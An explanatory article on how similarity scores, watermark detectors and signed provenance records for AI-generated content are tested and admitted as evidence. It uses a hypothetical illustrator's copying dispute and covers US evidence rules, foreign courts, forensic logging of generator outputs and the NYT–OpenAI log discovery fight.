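# Making similarity and provenance measurements of AI outputs hold up as evidence

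## What these measurements are asked to prove

People use similarity and provenance measurements to find out whether a text, image or other digital file copies something else, whether an AI system made it, or where it came from. A similarity measurement gives a number for how alike two items are. A provenance measurement examines a single file for traces of its origin, such as a hidden signal or a signed record. Companies use these tests for routine work like removing duplicates from a photo library, where a mistake does little harm. Lawyers and regulators now want to use them as evidence. The committee that drafts the US federal rules of evidence has considered proof produced by AI, and its chair, Furman (2026), gave the example of "a machine-learning program that compares two works of art to determine similarity" in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The committee worried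 that such a program might be unreliable in ways that are hard to detect from outside.

Suppose Ines Marlow, a children's book illustrator, publishes a book in 2024 with a watercolour of a heron in a yellow raincoat standing in a flooded library. Two years later she finds an online shop selling a poster of a heron in a yellow raincoat in a flooded railway station. The loose washes and tilted horizon look like hers, and a scrawl in the corner could pass for her signature. She believes someone typed her name into an image generator. The shop's owner says a freelancer painted the picture on a tablet, and sends the freelancer's file. The file includes a digital record that lists a drawing program and a date in October 2023, months before Marlow's book came out.

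Something close to this has happened to the illustrator Jason Seiler. Knowles (2025), in *Wheaton illustrator says AI ripped off his unique style*, reported that Seiler came across a caricature online that he had not drawn, but that looked like his work and bore his signature.

### Three claims in one quarrel

Marlow says that the poster copies her heron (the copying claim) and that an AI system made the poster (the AI-origin claim). She may have a particular system in mind. The shop says that the file came out of the freelancer's drawing program on the stated date and that nobody has altered it since (the source claim).

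Testing the copying claim means comparing two items, the poster and the heron. One common tool is a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that a program computes from an image so that slightly altered copies get nearly the same string. Another is an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model produces to represent an item, which lets a program calculate the distance between two items. If Marlow were a novelist, her expert would look for long runs of shared words instead.

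The AI-origin claim concerns only the poster, so testing it doesn't involve Marlow's heron. A watermark here is a hidden signal that a generator adds to content while making it and that a matching detector can find. A classifier is a model that guesses from an item's appearance alone whether AI made it. A watermark points to one system or family of systems, while a classifier usually guesses only whether some AI system made the item.

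The tool for the source claim is a record of origin, which is a cryptographically signed statement, attached to a file, about who or what made and edited it. The best-known example is C2PA, an industry standard.

A strong result on one claim leaves the others unproven. Suppose a detector finds a generator's watermark in the poster, with almost no chance of error. That casts doubt on the freelancer's story, but Marlow still has to prove copying, since the same generator can produce herons that aren't based on hers. She does now know whose training data to ask about. Or suppose the two pictures have nearly identical hashes. That is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show whether AI was used, because a person could have traced the heron by hand. A valid signature on the file shows that the holder of a certain key signed that statement and that the file has not changed since. The signature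 would be just as valid if the freelancer had pasted a generated picture into the drawing program.

Negative results are even weaker evidence. If the detector finds no watermark, the poster may still come from one of the many generators that use a different mark or none, or someone may have edited the mark away. A missing signed record also proves little, because many genuine files don't have one. The scrawl in the corner doesn't support any particular claim either. Seiler's signature on a drawing that was not his shows how little a visible mark proves about who made a picture.

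The evidence committee makes a similar distinction. Furman lists the reliability of acknowledged AI output and the detection of deepfakes (fakes that pass for authentic recordings or images) as two problems, and the committee is considering separate answers to them in the rules of evidence.

### What copying means in copyright law

The AI-origin and source claims are factual, but the copying claim contains a legal concept that is narrower than everyday speech suggests. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, a plaintiff can prove copying by proving that the defendant had access to her work and that the defendant's work is substantially similar to original elements of hers. Under the court's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined*, access means that whoever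 created the later work had a reasonable opportunity to see, read, hear or copy the earlier one beforehand.

The shop's file could matter to Marlow's case. If the record is genuine and the freelancer finished the picture in October 2023, the freelancer could not have had access through a book from 2024, and without access the claim ordinarily fails. Marlow could still win by showing a "striking" similarity, one close enough to point to copying by itself. Even if she proved access and similarity, the shop could respond with proof that the freelancer created the picture independently. In a 1971 case about a jeweller's pin, the same court agreed that the defendants had had access to the plaintiff's pin and that the resemblance was obvious, but upheld a finding that they had designed their own.

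For a generated image, the obvious place to look for access is the training data. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, a mathematical treatment of copyright protection for generative models, imagines a "clean room" in which the developer trains the model without the work in question and without anything derived from it. A fan's redrawing of Marlow's heron in the training data would violate the second condition, even if Marlow's original had never been there.

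Similarity counts only where it concerns protected expression, and copyright does not protect ideas. Cohen's example is a cookbook, whose text and pictures may be protected although the method of cooking a dish is not. Likewise, nobody owns the idea of a heron in a raincoat in a flooded building. Copyright also does not protect style "as a separate element of a work", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*. Others are therefore free to imitate Marlow's loose washes, though the Office adds that an artist may have a remedy if a request for a picture in her style reproduces protectible elements of a particular work. The boundary is contested, and the Office itself cites the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel for the view that "some of what we call style is copyrightable some of the time".

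Protection also varies in strength from work to work, which is a serious obstacle to reading a similarity score as a legal result. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from thin to thick. The thin protection of a standard product photograph covers only exact or nearly exact copies, while the thick protection of a novel with developed characters can extend to a version in entirely different words. A score can therefore mislead in either direction. Generators sometimes closely reproduce stock elements, such as the generic mannequin on which online shops display T-shirts, which Haviv and colleagues think copyright probably does not cover. They also show generated pictures of Super Mario that, as far as they know, match no image in the training data, yet a recognisable Mario can still infringe. If Marlow's heron is a developed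 character who appears throughout a book, the poster might infringe even though no patch of it matches any page.

Courts do not use a number to judge substantial similarity. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity—Extrinsic Test; Intrinsic Test* sets out two stages. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of specific expressive elements, which the judge can decide and on which experts may testify. The intrinsic test is whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel". The jury decides this, and expert testimony is inappropriate. An expert's similarity score could therefore be used only in the extrinsic test.

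Proof of factual copying does not by itself establish legal copying, as a recent case shows. The tattoo artist Kat Von D traced Jeffrey Sedlik's photograph of Miles Davis to make a photorealistic tattoo. According to a law firm's account, Haug Partners' *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict*, the facts were largely undisputed, but the jury found that the two works did not share a substantially similar concept and feel. Because she admitted tracing the photograph, no measurement could have strengthened Sedlik's proof of factual copying. A panel of three judges upheld the verdict. In June 2026 Chief Judge Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, vacated the panel's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. Sedlik's lawyer then urged that group to abolish the intrinsic test, as Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright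 Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported. A ruling in his favour could give objective comparison, and with it expert measurement, a larger part in such trials.

Some scholars would change the legal question. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) think substantial similarity is a poor test for generative AI, which can imitate style closely without copying content. They propose that an output should infringe a work if the system could not have generated the output without that work in its training data. Courts don't have to follow this proposal, but it would require comparing what a system can produce with and without Marlow's heron in its training data, rather than comparing two pictures.

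### Scores, thresholds and rates

A similarity measurement can help an expert judge whether a resemblance arose by chance. The Ninth Circuit describes a striking similarity as one "due to copying rather than coincidence, independent creation, or prior common source". An expert can count how often coincidence produces a given resemblance, and a few terms describe that count. The numbers that follow are invented.

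Marlow's expert computes a 64-bit perceptual hash for each picture and finds that the two hashes differ in 9 bits. This is the similarity score, which measures how alike two items are by one stated method. With this method, a lower score means more alike. The software declares a match when the score is at or below a threshold, here 10. To test how often the software is wrong, the expert compares Marlow's picture with 5,000 heron pictures by artists who never saw hers. These form the reference population, the set of items known not to match. The software flags 15 of them, a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent. The expert then makes 400 copies of Marlow's heron, cropping some, recolouring others and photographing a few off a wall. The software detects 340, a detection rate of 85 per cent. A threshold of 14 would detect more of the copies but also wrongly flag more of the unrelated pictures.

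The base rate is the share of items under test that are true matches. If 4 of the shop's 2,000 posters are copies of somebody's work, the base rate is 0.2 per cent. The hash software cannot supply this figure, so it has to come from other knowledge of the shop. The same flag deserves less trust where copies are rare. Experts can express the strength of a result separately from the base rate as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

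The reference population deserves the most suspicion of these ingredients because the meaning of the false positive rate depends on it. If the expert had used 5,000 holiday photographs, the software might have flagged none of them, but that low rate would not have addressed the shop's defence. The shop says another artist might paint a similar heron, using an unprotected idea in an unprotected style, and only a population of similar herons tests that. Even a good population leaves out the "prior common source". If Marlow and the freelancer both worked from the same stock photograph of a wading bird, their pictures could match closely without either having copied the other, and a rate measured on unrelated artists would not account for this.

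The same terms fit the AI-origin claim, where a false positive is a hand-painted picture that a detector or classifier attributes to AI. They fit signed records less well, because a signature either verifies or does not, and problems come from other causes, such as a stolen key or a false statement that someone signed correctly.

### One item or a whole system

A court hearing Marlow's case has to decide about one poster. According to *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), courts assess infringement by comparing two specific works, and plaintiffs suing the image company Stability AI struggled to plead some of their theories without comparing specific outputs with specific copyrighted works. Haviv and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no court had yet ruled decisively on infringing outputs, largely because plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence of them.

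A regulator usually judges a system over many thousands of items. It may want to know whether a company's generator marks its pictures dependably, or whether a filter stops copies from getting through. Suppose its inspectors generate 10,000 pictures and the company's detector finds the watermark in 9,700. That 97 per cent is more or less the answer the regulator needs, and it can compare the figure with whatever the rule requires. The same figure helps Marlow's judge weigh the detector's result on the poster, but the judge still has to reach a decision about that one poster.

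Conversely, one generated heron that plainly copies Marlow's could win her case but would give a regulator little evidence of how often the system copies, especially if the user described her picture down to the raincoat buttons. Haviv and colleagues make a similar complaint about research that extracts passages of *The Great Gatsby* from language models by prompting them with passages from the same book. They want researchers to treat benchmark results on copying as signals for reducing the risk rather than as findings of infringement.

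Still, the court sometimes needs evidence beyond the single item in front of it. Haviv and colleagues would ask of any output, among other things, whether the similarity persists across diverse prompts and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original. Examining one poster can't answer either question. Marlow's expert would have to run the generator many times, both with plain requests for a heron in the rain and with requests that use her name, and count the similar outputs. If the expert cites the regulator's 97 per cent, the shop's lawyer can fairly object that the inspectors measured it on fresh files straight from the generator, while Marlow may have only a photograph of a printed poster.

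## What courts require of technical evidence

The shop's lawyer objects that inspectors measured the 97 per cent on fresh files, not on photographs of posters. In a US federal court the judge has to deal with that objection before the jury hears the figure. The main tool for doing so is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses. Under the version in force since December 2023, the side offering the expert (the proponent) must show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets four requirements:

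- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury, or a judge sitting alone, to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

Marlow's hash comparison probably helps jurors, who can't tell by eye how often two unrelated heron pictures look this alike. Her 5,000 unrelated heron pictures are the data, and the software is the method. Had the expert tried only fifty pictures and found no false match, the true false positive rate could still be several per cent. The fourth requirement is the most likely to cause trouble, because a sound method can fail it if the expert used it on the wrong kind of item. Marlow may have only a photograph of a printed poster, and only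 a few of the 400 test copies were photographs of a picture on a wall.

The "more likely than not" burden applies to the testimony, so a judge who admits the hash result has found that it is probably reliable, not that the poster is probably a copy. The drafters wrote the burden into the text because, as Furman recounts, many courts and litigants had been treating the requirements as something for the jury to weigh. The 2023 amendment also changed the last requirement to focus on the expert's opinion, and the committee's note warned forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty for subjective methods. An expert whose method has a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent can report that rate but can't tell the jury that the poster is certainly a copy.

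### Daubert and the reliability of a method

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court gave federal judges a set of factors for assessing a scientific method, now called the Daubert factors: whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned an engineer who blamed a blowout on a defect after inspecting the tyre by sight and touch. The Court held that judges must check the reliability of technical experts as well as scientists, and may choose the factors that suit the case.

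A perceptual hash does well on testability, since anyone with the software and the two pictures can repeat the comparison. Its error rate is harder to establish, because a vendor's published rate may come from tests on holiday photographs rather than watercolours. It is weakest on standards. No authority has set 10 bits as the threshold for watercolours, and an expert who chose 10 after seeing that the poster scored 9 would not be applying a standard.

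A 2025 ruling on patent scores suggests how a judge might treat a similarity score. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a Delaware patent case, the defendant's damages expert relied on two commercial tools that rate patents. He could not explain how one tool calculated its "Combined Patent Impact" score. He understood the other tool, but had given its input factors equal weight without any reason connecting them to a patent's value. The court excluded his testimony. This account of the case, by the lawyers Barrington Dyer, Jacob Karim and Curtis Park, is reproduced in the agenda book that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) prepared for its May meeting. An expert who averaged a hash score, an embedding distance and a colour comparison into "91 per cent similar" would invite the same objection about unjustified weights, even if he or she could explain each part.

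In *Matter of Weber*, which a New York court decided in October 2024, an expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages to a trust. By the same lawyers' account, he could not recall what he had typed into it, which sources it drew on or how it worked. The court tried Copilot itself and got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt. It found nothing in the record to show that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this task. The judge added that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a court should hold a hearing on whether to admit it.

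How much explanation a judge will want matters especially for embeddings. Marlow's expert can walk a jury through a perceptual hash because it follows a fixed procedure, but nobody can explain in the same way why a trained model placed two herons close together. In a 2025 article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpts, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney say that no expert will be able to explain exactly how a machine-learning model reached its findings. They also give the counterargument that satisfactory testing of the model could replace an explanation. This is persuasive, since courts have long accepted instruments because tests showed they were accurate.

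### States that ask about general acceptance

Some states, including New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Washington, use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected evidence from an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a novel scientific method must have gained general acceptance in its field. A court can therefore exclude a new method that has excellent test results, and the outcome often depends on which field the judge consults.

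In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case in Seattle's county court, the defence offered a phone video that its expert had sharpened with commercial AI software. The judge excluded the video because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique. *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), a note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that the judge also feared the enhanced version would capture the jury's attention. Marlow's expert could run into the same problem by sharpening a blurry photograph of the poster with an AI tool before computing its hash, because the expert would then be comparing Marlow's heron with details that the tool had supplied.

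### Showing that a file is what a party says it is

Authenticity is a separate requirement from reliability and is much easier to meet. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what its proponent claims. The freelancer's testimony that the file is the picture he painted will usually be enough, and the jury decides whether to believe him.

The Iowa Supreme Court recently applied its state's version of the rule in *State v. Amyda*. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that police never recovered the device that recorded a video of a sexual assault, and could not establish the file's digital history. The court held that it was enough that the victim recognised her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone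 had manipulated this video.

Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's results by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Since 2017, Rule 902 has let parties do some of this by written certification. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify a record that an electronic system generated, such as a detector's log. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device or file, usually by comparing cryptographic hashes, which change if even a single bit of the file changes. A perceptual hash can't show that a copy is exact because it tolerates small changes.

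A certificate under Rule 902(14) can show that the shop's copy matches the freelancer's file bit for bit, but the file may not have been genuine in the first place. A certificate for a watermark detector's log does not stop the other side from arguing that the detector is unreliable, a point Furman repeats from the original note to Rule 902(13). In a December 2025 article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also excerpts, Rewald and Simon wrote that courts had yet to test adequately how far signed records of origin, such as C2PA's, satisfy admissibility requirements.

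### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it doesn't clearly cover a case where Marlow hires no expert, uploads both pictures to a comparison website and brings the printout to court. It also doesn't clearly cover a shop assistant who runs the comparison with no idea how the program works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), says that no rule squarely stops even a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

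The evidence committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the standards of Rule 702. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*, the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the draft for comment. The judiciary published it in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Lawyers were sceptical at the first hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

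At its May 2026 meeting, the committee preferred a redraft that covers "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence, a phrase most commenters had thought too broad. The redraft requires reasonable notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, and lets the judge rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The new wording could matter for the measurements in Marlow's case. An embedding plainly falls within the new definition because it comes from a trained model, but lawyers could argue about whether a perceptual hash that follows a fixed formula does.

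The draft note to the rule is useful even without the rule, because it lists what the committee thinks a judge should examine. The judge would look at whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and what access the opposing side has to it. A company that keeps its watermark detector secret would struggle on independent evaluation and on access.

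The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has grown stricter about systems that nobody can explain. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), a proponent could overcome the lack of an explanation by showing how the machine was trained and establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The May 2026 draft adds that the proponent should ordinarily make that showing through an expert.

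The committee decided to hear from technologists and lawyers in the autumn before any new round of comment on the redraft. Supporters of a rule, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, say that parties already offer AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. In Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Judge Richard Sullivan argued that a system may be reliable even when no witness can explain how it learned, and that the usual Daubert analysis won't work for such a system.

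Opponents of the proposed rule object for different reasons. A few commenters saw no problem yet to solve. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Testimony in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included a request for standards written for machines rather than borrowed from "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". The practical objection to that request is that the same hash comparison would face different standards depending on whether an expert testified about it.

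Bellin would leave Rule 702 alone and extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what someone else told them. The committee had thought it a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that hearsay law already has a developed set of exceptions for sorting trustworthy statements from untrustworthy ones.

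The dispute matters less to Marlow than it may seem. If she calls a competent expert, Rule 702 already governs the software behind the expert's opinion. Rule 707 would mostly affect a party that wants to use the software's result without paying for an expert.

### Deepfake challenges

The committee has also drafted, but not approved, a Rule 901(c) for evidence that one side calls an AI fabrication. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a)'s. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily meet this standard, because the witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is real.

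If the shop offered the freelancer's file as a genuine painting from October 2023, Marlow could use a watermark result as opening evidence, and the freelancer's word alone would probably no longer be enough. Other facts could serve too. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a September 2026 memo in which Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, suggested eight kinds of supporting fact, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing native file and the proponent's known use of generative AI tools. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what people can see or hear in the item. According to Brinsa, the draft exempts an item that a party offers because it is fake, so Marlow could still put the poster in evidence as an AI picture.

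The main argument against the rule is that courts have seen few such disputes. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body, surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied, 15 had handled a challenge to a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The response rate was 45 per cent, and the survey left out state courts and could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa recounts a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings helped lead to an indictment, although nobody has established that AI made them. The committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey reply.

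State courts have handled crude fakes without a new rule. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), California judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness in a video spoke in a flat voice and kept repeating the same facial expressions. She concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake and dismissed their case. She could detect this fake by watching and listening, but that may not be enough for better ones.

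The committee took up deepfakes again in Boston on 15 October 2026, with a panel of specialists. By Brinsa's account, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She added that each company runs its own watermarking system and that none will ever be completely reliable. Brinsa rightly treats this as one company lawyer's prediction, but a party relying on a classifier should expect to hear it in cross-examination. Five days after the meeting, Brinsa still described Rule 901(c) as an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Neither draft rule is in force, so Rules 702, 901 and 902 still govern these measurements.

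### England, Germany and Ontario

If Marlow sued in England, she would first need the court's permission to use an expert. English civil courts must restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. Experts owe their main duty to the court, which can also direct both sides to share one. English judges consider reliability, and the practice directions for criminal cases tell them to consider factors such as a method's margin of uncertainty. But a judge sitting without a jury often admits contested expert evidence and then gives it little weight.

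English criminal courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption drew heavy criticism after the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on it. The presumption could also apply to a watermark detector, and defendants will seldom have access to the detector's code to look for faults.

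German civil courts have no jury and no equivalent of the Daubert hearing. The court normally appoints the expert. A report that Marlow commissioned would count as part of her own argument, though the judge would have to engage with it. Judges weigh the evidence freely but must give reasons. They must be personally convinced to a degree that leaves no serious practical doubt, which is a stricter standard than the American "more likely than not". If a document carries a qualified electronic signature, a type that EU law regulates closely, the court treats it as genuine unless facts raise serious doubt that the key's owner made the statement. An ordinary C2PA signature does not automatically qualify.

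Ontario's draft rules are closer to the American proposals, and stricter in places. According to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026), a court could require a party offering evidence it acknowledges is AI-generated to identify the system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and the proof of its validity. If the court found that a party had not disclosed that material was AI-generated, it would presume the material inadmissible. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the draft, expected revised text in November 2026.

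Prompts were the hard part because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. Under the draft, a party could withhold them, but the judge could then refuse the evidence. Lauwers gives the example of asking for a comparison of a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, rather than a comparison of the worker's *lack* of productivity. Marlow's expert would face the same question about disclosing the prompts for the generator runs, and a judge who can't see them has little reason to trust the count of similar pictures.

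## Collecting and preserving AI outputs

Marlow's expert plans to run an image generator many times and count the pictures that resemble her heron. The shop's lawyer can check that count only if the expert records how each picture was generated, and this usually can't be reconstructed later. The generator's company may change its model from one month to the next. Even an unchanged model picks at random among likely outputs, which is probably why the judge in *Matter of Weber* got a new figure from Copilot each time.

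### What to write down

The expert needs the exact prompt and everything else the system received, including earlier messages in the conversation, uploaded pictures and any standing instructions saved in the account. Some products rewrite the prompt before passing it to the image model, and the expert should save the rewritten text too if the product displays it.

A company can update a model without changing the name users see, so the expert should record the date and time of each output, and the dated version identifier if there is one. The expert should also record the settings, including the temperature, which controls how much randomness the system uses, and the seed, the number used to start the random choices. With the same model, settings and seed, the other side can often reproduce the same picture. For a chatbot, the expert should also note whether it could search the web. If it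 could open a newspaper's page, a copied paragraph may have come from that page rather than from what the model retained from training, and copying from the page is a different accusation.

The expert has to keep failures and refusals as well as close copies, because the number of attempts matters as much as any single result. Three close copies in five attempts support a very different conclusion from three in 50,000.

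Many companies run filters, software that blocks or alters an output before the user sees it. Filters are harder to record because users usually can't tell whether one acted. The expert can at least note whether an output came from the company's public website or its API, the interface through which programmers send requests directly to a model, since the company may filter the two differently. Only the company knows which filter ran on a given day, so a party may have to ask for that information in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material.

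The expert keeps each original file rather than a screenshot, and computes its cryptographic hash as soon as it is saved. A hash alone can't date a file, but if the expert sends the list of hashes to the shop's lawyer the same day, the date is hard to dispute, and the hashes reveal nothing about the pictures.

### Four phases of one investigation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a guide to computer forensics, SP 800-86, in 2006. It mainly covers security incidents such as break-ins, but its four phases (collection, examination, analysis and reporting) suit Marlow's expert well. The figures in this example are invented.

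In the collection phase, investigators gather data without altering it, starting with whatever is likely to disappear first. Here that is the online generator, which the company could withdraw at any time. The expert sends it 300 plain requests for a heron in the rain and 300 that add Marlow's name. She also sends 300 requests with Marlow's name to an older model that anyone can download, released before the heron book came out. This older model is a negative control. It may have learned Marlow's style from her earlier books, but it can't have copied this heron, so any match in its outputs is false. The expert logs and hashes all 900 results, locks away a master copy, and records the name of everyone who later handles the files.

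Examination means extracting the relevant items from everything collected. The expert works on copies whose hashes she has checked. She sets aside 22 refusals and runs the perceptual hash on the rest, using a threshold of 10 that was set before she started. The software flags no images from the plain requests, 7 from the requests with Marlow's name and 1 from the older model.

In the analysis phase, the expert works out what those flags mean. The single false match shows that coincidence or a shared style occasionally produces a flag. Seven flags are more than she would expect from those causes alone, but she still looks at each picture. Three share only a pale background and a dark vertical shape with Marlow's page, while the other four repeat its arrangement of floating books.

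The report then lists the tools and their versions, all 900 attempts, the refusals and the three weak matches. Under the guide, an analyst who can't choose between plausible explanations should report each. One explanation is that the generator copies Marlow's heron only when a user asks for her by name. The expert has no evidence of what the freelancer typed, so she can't say whether that happened with the poster.

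### Copying on request and copying in ordinary use

The expert elicited these pictures with prompts meant to bring out copying if the model was capable of it. Copies elicited this way can support a claim that the model retained a work, while outputs sampled from ordinary use can show how often customers received copies, which bears more directly on harm to the market.

The two kinds of evidence conflict in a lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers have brought against OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan. The suit is partly over articles that ChatGPT allegedly reproduced, which the filings call "regurgitation". The Times attached examples to its complaint as Exhibit J. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the Times of going to elaborate lengths to "intentionally manipulate prompts in order to manufacture forced regurgitation". In March 2026,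 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

The protection for a lawyer's preparatory work limits such requests. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 ruling in a California case brought by authors, the judge treated prompts written by the authors' lawyers as a record of the lawyers' thinking. The authors had to disclose the prompts and account settings behind the outputs quoted in their complaint, but not their unsuccessful tests. The rule is reasonable for lawyers, but without the unsuccessful tests nobody can calculate how often the tests succeeded. Marlow would do better to have an expert run the tests and disclose all of them than to have her lawyer run them and quote the best results.

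Both sides in New York later commissioned larger studies. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its September request for judgment without a trial, contains these figures:

| Study | Method | Result as OpenAI reports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, sampled logs | Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works | 24 verbatim instances |
| OpenAI's expert, prompts about articles | More than 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen works | No instances |
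| OpenAI's expert, adversarial prompts | More than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 works | On average, 2.3% of the works' content |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | More than 250 million prompts, some to non-public models or with settings available only through the API | Partial copying of under 2.6% of works, on average under 4.4% of each |

When a test finds nothing in 68,000 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 68,000, or 44 per million, by the usual rule of thumb. That limit is far above the rate OpenAI's expert found in the logs. It could be higher still, because the 68,000 outputs cover only 710 works and so are not all independent.

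The publishers' result also looks different as a share of the works than as a number of works. OpenAI stresses that 250 million prompts, using techniques no ordinary user would try, drew only fragments from a small share of the works. But the Times alone asserts about six million articles, so a share just under 2.6 per cent could mean that the model reproduced some text from more than 150,000 works. Those fragments would be evidence that the model can reproduce parts of the works, but not that any reader ever received one.

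### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

Marlow's expert can collect elicited outputs herself. Outputs from ordinary use are stored on the company's servers. In the New York case, the two sides have argued for nearly two years about which conversations OpenAI had to keep and hand over.

The publishers told the court in January 2025 that OpenAI was deleting logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). In May she ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. OpenAI objected in a filing that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users without any evidence to justify it (OpenAI, 2025, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*). The district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg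 Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed, but reserved the right to ask for more. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers themselves conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with their infringement claims. The publishers replied in a letter that OpenAI's privacy concern was a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

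Wang ordered production of the whole sample on 7 November 2025, and Stein affirmed her ruling in January. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as finding her rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". OpenAI complains that Wang and the Times both relied on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million user conversations, without filtering them for relevance, in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by music publishers.

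Producing everything also lets the other side check the measurement. If OpenAI had run the search itself and handed over only the matches, the publishers could not have tested how much the search missed or tried a looser definition of copying on the same conversations.

In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that ChatGPT generated these 88 million logs before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation. OpenAI had objected that the sets were unrepresentative and came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million.

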